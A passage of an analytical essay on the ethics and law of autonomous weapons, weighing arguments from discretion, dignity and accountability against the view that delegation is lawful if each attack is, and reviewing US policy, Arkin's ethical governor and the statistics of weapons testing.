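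The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot it classed as unlawful, and believes that such machines might obey the law better than soldiers do. Asaro answers that the empirical question of whether a machine could reach an acceptable error rate is separate from the moral question of whether it should make the decision at all. He compares the decision to a trial, where the defendant has the right to challenge the rules and how the court applies them, and no accuracy score would justify replacing the judge with a program. He also requires that the person deciding have time, training and adequate information, so a token human would not be enough.

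The comparison with a trial is weak, because soldiers lying in ambush owe the enemy no hearing. The Israeli lawyer Eliav Lieblich shares Asaro's conclusion but concedes that such arguments do not explain why due process belongs in warfare. He and Eyal Benvenisti try to explain why in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), and Lieblich set out their explanation for the CCW's experts that April in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

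One argument against delegating the decision to kill starts from the claim that most wars now set a well-equipped state against an armed group, in territory where no functioning government protects the inhabitants. On this view, the attacking state decides what happens to individuals there much as a public authority does at home, so it owes them some of the same duties. One is the duty not to "fetter" a discretionary power, which means that an official must consider each case and may not decide in advance to ignore its facts. Lieblich reads Additional Protocol I's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians as a duty to keep exercising discretion until just before firing. A machine cannot reflect on its own reasoning, so its software binds the commander's discretion from activation onwards. He concludes that the machine may not make the final decision to kill, even if it would have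 produced a good result.

In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, one of the cases Lieblich cites, a British ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had bought huge numbers of gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority may follow a general policy if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The duty therefore permits firm rules, but once a munition has lost contact with its operators, nobody can take anything new into account.

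Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whom Lieblich cites, reply that people do exercise the discretion, programmers when they write the software and the commander when choosing the place, the time and the type of target. Lieblich answers that a commander who cannot predict what the weapon will do has not exercised discretion over it, and that a weapon the commander can predict exactly is too simple to apply the law's complex standards.

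A commander can escape this dilemma without predicting each strike if anything the weapon could hit would be a lawful target. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic in an empty stretch of sea does not know which missile it will destroy, but has judged that anything fast, close and approaching will be a missile, so no weighing is left to the gun. The captain may be wrong, as when USS Jarrett's gun fired at chaff, but a person still made the judgement. The dilemma is much harder to escape in a town. Lieblich adds that even where only soldiers are present, somebody has to notice if one of them is wounded or trying to surrender.

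Armies also bind the discretion of people. A gun crew ordered to shell a set of coordinates is not meant to decide again whether to attack, and must refuse only if the order is manifestly unlawful. Lieblich distinguishes shells from autonomous weapons because circumstances rarely change between firing and impact. Landmines can wait for years, and he suggests that they may be unlawful for the same reason he gives against autonomous weapons. But if the distinction depends on the interval, a weapon that searches for forty seconds binds discretion hardly more than a shell does. On this reasoning, the law should limit how long and where a weapon may search rather than ban delegation altogether.

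### Killing without recognising a life

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put the argument from dignity to the United Nations Human Rights Council in 2013. With one unstated step filled in, it runs like this:

1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that anyone who kills them must acknowledge.
2. To acknowledge it, the killer must understand what the death takes away and accept the moral cost.
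3. A machine can do neither. It has no morality and no life of its own to lose, and it only matches sensor readings to a profile.
4. The people who activated the machine cannot acknowledge the victim either, because they do not know who it will be.
5. The killing therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target.

The argument depends on an unstated premise about the users' ignorance. Without that premise, the person who activated the weapon could provide all the acknowledgment that dignity requires.

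In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch makes a similar case, objecting that algorithms reduce people to data points. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, it says the dignity concerns would remain even if the weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes". Heyns also gives a historical reason for keeping people responsible. The leaders who personally made the central decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and he thinks living with the consequences of those decisions moved them to do so. This is weak evidence for his view, since human decisions also produced the wars.

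Critics reply that artillery shells and mines don't understand anything either. Gunners in the First World War fired for days at squares on a map without knowing who was in them. If dignity requires someone to acknowledge each victim, those barrages violated it, and so has most bombing since. Heyns accepts part of this, since he counts the lack of human deliberation among the reasons for the ban on landmines. If he accepted all of it, his argument would condemn all anonymous killing and no longer single out autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, counts Heyns and Asaro among those who rely on dignity, and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among those who criticise doing so.

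Two narrower versions of the argument avoid some of this difficulty. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because killing becomes authorised and routine and moral restraint erodes. Only observation of soldiers could settle whether this happens. Saxon would reserve for people the decisions in which humanity and military necessity conflict, and would let machines act where soldiers act by instinct, as in close-quarters combat. This exception is odd, because an enemy at close quarters may be about to surrender.

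A better argument from dignity concerns the freedom to spare someone. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, develop it in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but hardly ever requires them, so soldiers can do less harm than the law allows. Programming a weapon to strike every lawful target it detects would turn that permission into an instruction, and more people would die even though every strike was lawful.

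*Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* (2025) cites the stories of "naked soldiers" that the philosopher Michael Walzer collected. In one, George Orwell, fighting in Spain, declined to shoot a man running along a trench holding up his trousers. In another, the poet Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, was looking through his rifle sights when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Human mercy is unreliable protection, but it is more than the sleeping conscripts in the desert would have against a munition whose target profile is the shape of a human body.

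Commanders could still exercise restraint in advance by making the target profile narrower than the law allows, for example by excluding soldiers who are moving away from the front. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that weapons capable of restraint would weaken their objection, though they see few signs that anyone plans to build them. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the objection. Their argument largely does not apply to decision-support systems, because an operator can still refuse to act on a recommendation.

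### Whether anyone can fairly take the blame

Suppose the artillery officer activates the loitering munition from the earlier example with a profile for howitzers. It finds one howitzer in a village square, beside a queue for bread, and kills thirty civilians in destroying it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that for some deaths of this kind nobody could fairly take the blame:

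1. A side fights justly only if someone can answer for each death it causes.
2. It is unfair to blame people for events that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The more autonomous a weapon becomes, the less its designers and commanders control or predict what it does.
4. Nobody can punish the machine itself, because it cannot suffer.
5. Beyond some degree of autonomy, therefore, nobody can fairly answer for the weapon's killings, and it is wrong to use it.

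Sparrow argues that someone must be answerable for killing in war, because this is the least respect that one side owes the other. In his view, an army that kills with nobody answerable treats its enemies like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable.

Sparrow's example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. Such a machine would have something like beliefs and aims of its own. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of his day were still comparable to long-range artillery, where the commander who orders the fire is responsible for shells that go astray. The munition over the village is much more like artillery than like his aircraft, so by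 his reasoning the officer can be held responsible for it.

Sparrow compares the more advanced machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control but are too young to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison refutes him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. An adult who hands a weapon to someone unfit to use it is negligent, as is one who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. That seems right whenever the misuse is foreseeable.

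Simpson and Müller concede that a weapon that meets a properly chosen standard of reliability may kill wrongly without anyone being to blame. They accept this as long as the weapon distributes risk fairly. Engineers likewise design a bridge to carry specified loads in specified conditions. If a flood of the kind expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. But people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas the villagers in the bread queue benefit from the munition only if it endangers them less than the shelling it replaces.

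### The threshold for a war crime

Criminal law leaves a wider gap than Sparrow's, and this one already affects ordinary weapons. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes only some breaches of the proportionality rule a crime:

| | Additional Protocol I, Article 51(5)(b) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker foresees | Harm that "may be expected" | Knowledge that the attack "will cause" harm |
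| Degree of civilian harm | "Excessive" | "Clearly excessive" |
| Military advantage | "Concrete and direct" | "Concrete and direct overall" |

The officer can therefore break the rule without committing the crime. The crime requires intentionally launching the attack, knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm. A footnote in the *Elements of Crimes*, which guides the court's judges, adds that the accused must have made that value judgement, based on the information available at the time.

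An officer who activates the munition knowing that the howitzer stands in the square and that villagers queue there every morning may well be guilty. An officer who never asked about the village is negligent, and negligence is not enough for this crime. The case is harder when an officer recognises a one-in-five chance of a massacre and takes the risk, which is recklessness. Under Article 30 of the statute, the accused must be aware that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events, and in the Bemba case in 2009 the court's judges read this as excluding recklessness. With an autonomous weapon, this harder case becomes the usual one, because the user seldom knows what the weapon will find.

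People who choose their own targets benefit from the same threshold. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but brought no war crimes charges, saying that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) also covers only international armed conflicts. The statute has no equivalent for wars against armed groups, which Lieblich expects to be the most likely setting for autonomous weapons.

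### Commander, operator, programmer and state

Lawyers often look to command responsibility to close the gap. Under this doctrine, a military commander answers for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Lawyers turn to it because "should have known" is close to a negligence standard, but the doctrine requires that a subordinate commit a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. Human Rights Watch's *The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots* (2015) describes what such a weapon does as acts that would be crimes if someone had done them with intent. Heyns, in his report to the United Nations, also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to make criminal liability fair, and suggested amending the doctrine.

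A simpler approach is to treat the munition as a weapon and the officer as the person who used it. The officer is then directly liable, and superiors are liable for the officer's crimes in the usual way. Prosecutors would not need to show that the machine was guilty, but they would still have to prove what the officer knew, so the law would have to punish recklessness as well. In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones. By that standard, someone who releases a munition over a crowded market, knowing it cannot tell fighters from shoppers, could be guilty. States can also prosecute negligence under their own military codes. These measures would allow courts to punish careless users, but not a careful officer whose well-tested weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, and it is hard to see why such an officer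 should be punished.

An operator who only activated the munition on orders may know less than the officer, but is answerable if a video feed showed the queue and there was time to break off the attack. Asaro warns against blaming the operator just because it is convenient. An operator with little training who must approve a stream of targets under pressure is less responsible for the outcome, and Asaro considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position.

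Programmers are even harder to hold responsible. Sparrow points out that the maker may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, so that the buyer accepted the risk. A system that learns may also act in ways its makers neither wanted nor predicted. The law professor Laurie Blank, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls a related problem "temporal accountability collapse", in which a classification error enters during training, years before the strike, and by the time someone dies it is hard to trace the error to the original human mistake. Heyns adds that probably no single person will understand how all the components interact, and that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so. A careless programmer is almost certainly not an accomplice to a war crime, though one who deliberately wrote a target profile for ambulances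 could be.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, another paper for the CCW's experts, reasons that if a soldier decides to deploy a weapon, everything the weapon does is attributable to the soldier's state. Showing that the state broke a rule can be harder, because some rules require fault. Geiss gives the example of a thoroughly tested weapon that a commander fields without negligence but that unexpectedly violates the law in a complicated battle. The proportionality rule raises this problem, because a massacre that no reasonable commander would have foreseen may not breach Article 51(5)(b).

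Geiss proposes two remedies, to be used together. States could accept strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove fault, or at least reverse the burden of proof. They could also take on detailed duties before deployment, such as fitting automatic shut-off devices, monitoring the weapon in real time and programming it to fire only after being fired upon. He cites the Space Liability Convention of 1972 as a precedent. Canada invoked that convention after a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

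Compensation would help the families in the village, but it would not condemn anyone, and a rich state could treat it as a running cost. Human Rights Watch insists that the law requires personal accountability for war crimes. Sparrow wanted a person to accept responsibility for taking a life, and a payment from a treasury does not meet that demand. Heyns suggested that armed forces assign responsibility in advance and record each lethal strike for review. An officer who accepted the role on those terms could not fairly complain about having to answer for the risk. Since states can close most of the gap by changing their rules, the argument supports new liability rules more strongly than it supports a ban.

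### Who holds the view now

The main advocates are campaigners. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 organisations, according to *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In March 2026 it told the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons, that responsibility cannot pass to machines, a point already in the Group's draft text. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) records its further claim that accountability is possible only under "meaningful human control", meaning that people understand and influence a weapon's use enough to make its strikes their own decisions. If responsibility always stays with people, there is strictly speaking no responsibility gap. The campaigners' real complaint is that responsibility may stay with people who don't deserve it because they had too little control.

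Campaigners now demand less than their principles require. Asaro wanted a human decision "in each and every use of force". On 12 November 2026, shortly before a CCW review conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a protocol to prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch 2026). The ICRC's treaty proposals also combine bans with restrictions. Anyone who agrees to regulate some autonomous weapons accepts that delegation is sometimes permissible.

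Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and the Holy See, a party to the CCW, repeated this in *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on artificial intelligence. The United States appears to be moving in the opposite direction. A Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

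### If the machine made fewer errors

Suppose human crews attacking a set of targets would kill a hundred civilians, and autonomous weapons attacking the same targets would kill sixty. Someone who holds that delegation is always wrong must prefer the crews and accept forty more deaths. Lieblich calls this an awkward position for those who object on principle. Heyns was prepared to accept it, writing that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify the weapon. But the forty civilians also have dignity, and it is difficult to justify giving the manner of an enemy soldier's death more weight than their lives.

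Lieblich and Benvenisti give two reasons for their duty of discretion. The first is that rigid rules produce bad decisions in the long run. This would no longer hold if a machine's record stayed good over many years and many kinds of battle. The second is that each person deserves individual consideration. This would still hold however good the machine became, but only for those who accept that an army owes its enemies something like the duties of a public authority, and few governments accept that. With a better machine, Sparrow's argument would apply to fewer deaths, but it would be as hard as before to hold anyone responsible for each of them.

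Shany and Shereshevsky's objection would survive best, because they assume a weapon that obeys the law perfectly. Their objection applies to attacks on people, whom a soldier might choose to spare. It gives no reason to require a sailor to decide whether to shoot down a missile six seconds from the ship. Sparrow moved towards a similar distinction in *Robots and respect* (2016). He found the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings stronger than critics had usually admitted, but still held that there was something wrong with such targeting.

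## The case that delegation is lawful if each attack is lawful

Most military lawyers who defend autonomous weapons argue that a machine does not need to be able to reason about the law, because the duties in the law of armed conflict fall on people. The US Department of Defense takes this position in its law of war manual, reasoning that an inanimate object cannot have an obligation. The duties concern what people attack and how much civilian harm they expect to cause, and no article of Additional Protocol I requires a person to pick each target individually. On this view, an officer may activate a weapon if everything it is likely to strike is a lawful target and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

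### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher 2013), written by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, makes the fullest version of the argument. It responds to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban, and accuses the report of confusing the law on weapons with the law on their use. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even when used against soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully, for example to murder a prisoner.

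Apart from treaties on particular arms, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it is of a nature to cause superfluous injury, if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects. Autonomy has little to do with the rule on injury, since a bullet wounds a soldier the same way whether a person or a computer chose him. It also has little to do with the rule on effects, since a robot that spread a contagious disease would be illegal because of the disease.

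Under the remaining rule, on directing a weapon, critics object that a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher answer with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1991. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert, so the Scud itself was not unlawful. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish civilians is lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, or against warships far from any shipping route.

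Those who hold that delegation is lawful attach conditions to it. The weapon must be able to stay inside a set area, and arguably to stop after a set time, because few places stay empty of civilians for long. An anti-personnel weapon built for cities must be able to tell fighters from residents. Otherwise it is unlawful in itself, because it could not be used discriminately in any situation it was built for. An officer who has sensors that would help distinguish military from civilian aircraft must use them where airliners fly.

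Human Rights Watch also relied on the Martens clause, first adopted in 1899, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause only fills gaps, and that so many treaties now regulate weapons that it will hardly ever make an otherwise lawful weapon illegal. They are right about what the clause says. But campaigners think that existing treaties do not cover the delegation of a decision to kill, and the number of treaties does not show otherwise.

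Schmitt and Thurnher hold that military necessity applies only through the specific rules, so it adds almost no restriction of its own. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a robot that keeps attacking someone who has stopped fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat already covers this case. On their view, a lone lookout whom a patrol could safely capture has no more protection from an autonomous munition than from a sniper.

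### What the commander has to decide

Several of the rules call for judgement, which Schmitt and Thurnher do not expect machines to exercise in the foreseeable future, so people would exercise it in advance. Programmers or operators would turn their judgements into numerical thresholds beyond which the weapon will not fire, including preset limits on civilian harm. The commander would then decide whether a weapon with those thresholds will behave lawfully at a given place and time, which requires knowing the judgements built into the software as well as the weapon's range and blast radius.

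Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers read this to mean enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, not any doubt at all. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine software that lowers the probability that someone is a combatant if the figure is small enough to be a child, and raises it if the figure fires a weapon. They admit that such software would be very difficult to write. Someone would still have to set the level of doubt at which the weapon holds its fire. A level that is reasonable in the middle of a battle may be unreasonable in a quiet district, and a commander who cannot adjust it must keep the weapon out of the district.

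The longer a weapon operates after the last human input, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not foresee, and the harder it becomes to call the decision to use it reasonable. For example, the weapon may rely on a study of when people in an area go to work or to market, and those habits change.

The duty of precaution restricts the commander further. Suppose the artillery officer wants to send the loitering munition after howitzers in countryside with scattered villages. If a reconnaissance drone could first narrow down where the howitzers are, and the officer can spare one without undue risk, the officer must use it. The officer must also choose the least harmful means, so using the munition is illegal if a crewed weapon would destroy the howitzers with fewer civilian deaths and no serious added danger to the crew.

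Schmitt and Thurnher consider this last requirement the key to the controversy, because it can also favour autonomous weapons. If such a weapon would kill fewer civilians than any available alternative, a ban would leave commanders lawfully using something worse. They cite two disasters as evidence that people are a poor benchmark. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down. These cases show that human involvement does not always prevent such mistakes, but they do not show that a machine deciding alone would have done better, since in each case a person also set the conditions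 that made the mistake possible.

### A bomb or a drone for the same building

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, extends the argument to a city, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher relied mostly on deserts and open sea. In its example, an enemy command centre stands next to an office building. Five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, usually work in the centre alongside the officers. The article stipulates that the centre is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would not be excessive.

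The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger the offices next door. The attacker could instead send a small armed quadcopter that identifies uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The quadcopter will probably kill every soldier inside. It will also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol.

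It seems that the drone breaks the principle of distinction and the bomb does not, because the drone picks out civilians and shoots them. The article denies this:

1. Distinction governs attacks, and an attack is an act, which requires someone who can act.
2. The drone is not an agent. After activation it only carries out a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory.
3. The only attack is therefore the commander's, and the commander has directed it at a military objective, the command centre.
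4. A bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. If that does not make the bombing unlawful, the drone's poorer-than-human eyesight does not make its use unlawful.
5. The expected civilian deaths fall within the proportionality limit for both weapons, and they are lower for the drone. The duty to minimise civilian harm therefore requires the commander to use it.

The third step is open to challenge. When a commander bombs the building, the building is the target and the cleaner dies because she is in it, whereas a commander who sends the drone has chosen it because it leaves the building standing and attacks people one at a time. If each person it shoots is an object of attack, the commander must do everything feasible to verify that each is a combatant, and knows beforehand that this will fail for three to five of them. An officer who ordered soldiers to shoot anyone holding something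 with a long handle would have trouble defending the order. The article's legal conclusion is therefore less secure than its moral one, which is supported by the fact that most people who work in the building would prefer that the attacker send the drone.

The commander in the example can compare the weapons only because someone has established that the drone will kill three to five civilians, not fifteen. The article accepts that the argument requires such estimates, and makes the use of an autonomous weapon depend on whether it is predictable enough for the particular mission.

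### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's governor, which Asaro criticised, attempts to build the legal limits into the weapon. Arkin considered breaking the law less often than soldiers do a modest target for a machine. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines questioned in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating them. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he thought a machine's lack of self-preservation would help.

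Arkin worked on the design from 2006 with funding from the US Army, and he and his colleagues described a working prototype of the governor in 2009. It sits between the part of the robot's software that proposes a strike and the weapon itself. Permission to fire starts as "false", and the software changes it to "true" only at the end of a series of checks:

1. A commander must have authorised lethal force for the mission, and a named person must have accepted responsibility for it.
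2. The software converts sensor data into statements, such as "the target is a tank" or "the target is inside a cemetery". If it has not identified the target with enough certainty, it withholds fire.
3. It compares the proposed strike with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when to shoot). If the strike violates even one, it withholds fire.
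4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an order in the mission or the rules of engagement that requires force against this target. If it finds none, it withholds fire.
5. It compares the available weapons and aiming points and picks the combination with the least expected civilian harm. If even that exceeds the permitted level, it withholds fire.

In logical form, with each term either true or false:

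fire = authorised AND identified AND (no prohibition violated) AND (at least one obligation applies) AND (harm within limit)

A single false term stops the strike. The fourth check is stricter than the law, because the governor will not allow an attack just because the target is lawful. This partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's worry that programming turns a permission into an instruction. But if the rules of engagement require the robot to destroy every howitzer it finds, howitzers will always pass the fourth check. An operator could also override the governor, either to allow a strike or to stop one.

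The researchers tested the prototype governor on simulated unmanned aircraft. One scenario was based on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when a drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters standing in rows at a funeral. American forces held their fire because the men were in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor identified the same prohibition and did not allow the aircraft to fire.

This test shows that software can apply a rule once it has the facts. The programmers supplied those facts, including who the men were and where the cemetery was, so the simulation did not test the second check, which all the later ones depend on. A governor that mistakes a cleaner's mop for a rifle will apply its prohibitions correctly and still fire on the cleaner. Arkin presented the work as a proof of concept and later supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet his standard.

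No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with Arkin's governor, but parts of the idea have survived. Arkin's own group adapted it for a robot that would mediate between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. In Australia, Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a much narrower version for weapons, which would check only for things that are nearly always protected, such as anything marked with the red cross emblem, and refuse to strike them. This version could work with much less capable sensors. In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called ASIMOV to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system handles it. DARPA is funding this work before anyone has built the machine, which suggests that it also considers testing harder than building.

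### How the United States applies the argument

American policy comes closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's view than any other state's published rules. Its central text is still the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), first issued in 2012. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told the CCW's experts in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

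The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who must act before each strike, though outsiders often assume it does. The phrase does not appear in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out while the department was preparing the 2023 version. Michael Horowitz, the official who led that revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It controls weapons through procedure, chiefly testing, legal review and approval by senior officials.

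In 2026 the administration began to rewrite these rules. Early that year, an order required companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase expresses the view that the law alone should set the limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March. Anthropic's objection was about performance, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough.

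President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. The update must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The published text does not mention the directive's best-known phrase, human judgement over the use of force, so it neither preserves nor removes that phrase.

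The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the revision, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say how the revision treats human judgement. The Pentagon may have issued it without an announcement, as it did when it changed its joint targeting doctrine in April.

That doctrine sets out how the American armed forces choose what to strike. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it says that a person currently initiates actions and describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine's language is conditional and comes from a chapter on the future. Schmitt and Thurnher predicted this shift in 2013 because they expected combat to become too fast for human operators and the enemy to jam the links to remotely controlled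 aircraft. They also noted that a single Predator drone could need about 55 people to run it. The doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply those guidelines.

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would give these weapons their own institution. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead it and a date of 1 October 2027 for a first working version. The president can create the command and then notify Congress, but the commander needs Senate confirmation and the wider budget powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through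 Project Agincourt*. The memo's mission statement is about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Many of these will be piloted drones or supply vehicles, so creating the command would not in itself mean that more machines choose their own targets.

### Whether anyone can test the results beforehand

A rule about results protects civilians only if someone can predict those results. A rifle's effects are easy to predict because it fires where the soldier points it. If nobody can say how often an autonomous weapon will mistake a farm vehicle for a howitzer, the commander cannot judge whether activating it near a village is reasonable, and the rule can only be used to assess the damage afterwards. This is the most serious objection to the approach. Defenders of the approach reply that the law already requires states to examine weapons before using them.

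Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that customary law also requires states outside the protocol, such as the United States, to review new weapons before using them. American policy is to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and to review significant modifications.

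These reviews cover less than the reply implies. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes superfluous injury and whether an attacker can direct it at a military objective. They consider its intended use and need not foresee every misuse. As Schmitt and Thurnher themselves explain, the lawyers normally leave out proportionality and precautions, because those depend on the circumstances of each attack. Leaving them out makes sense for a rifle, whose user will assess the circumstances before firing. But it also allows the lawyers to approve an autonomous weapon without asking how it will behave near civilians queuing for bread, and the commander may have no other expert opinion to rely on. Each state also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

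The argument assumes that the commander has information that must come from testing. Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If a weapon passed such tests, the results would give the commander much of that information.

Testing this would take thousands of trials. Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that the munition mistakes a civilian lorry for a howitzer no more than once in a thousand encounters. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 trials. The munition would have to encounter about 3,000 lorries without an error. If it made a single error, the army would need about 4,700 trials in total to be equally confident. Even with an error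 rate within the army's limit, a thousand munitions that each encountered fifty lorries could be expected to strike up to fifty lorries in total.

Simulation can supply that many trials, but it cannot guarantee that they resemble the war. The simulated lorries must vary as real ones do, with mud on them, tarpaulins over them and pipes sticking out of the back. An enemy who learns which features the munition detects will put howitzers under farm covers and make decoys out of farm machinery. If the war differs from the trials in ways that matter, running more of the same trials will not correct the estimate.

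Systems that learn make this harder. An engineer can read the rule that makes Phalanx discard contacts moving away from the ship, but a neural network trained on pictures of howitzers contains no such rule, so engineers can largely only guess how it will behave in untested conditions. If developers freeze the network after training, the army can at least test the version it will use. Each retraining produces a different network, and the old test results may no longer hold. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a new senior review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets or environment take it outside what officials approved. NSPM-11 also bars companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should prevent updates from making the tests obsolete without officials knowing.

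A weapon that kept learning during its mission would escape these safeguards, because nobody would have tested the version that fired. The directive does not expressly forbid such a weapon. It requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing, which works for a weapon that returns to base between updates but is of little use for a munition that alters itself in flight and then explodes. By Schmitt and Thurnher's own reasoning, a commander could almost never lawfully use such a weapon near civilians, because the decision to deploy it must rest on knowledge of how it will behave.

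The directive also leaves much of the detail on AI to other documents. It orders concrete, testable requirements for all the "non-AI elements" of these weapons, and has the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer define testable requirements for AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That is a fair criticism of its detail, though the general duty to test also applies to AI. NSPM-11 called for standard testing methods within 120 days, which would have meant early October.

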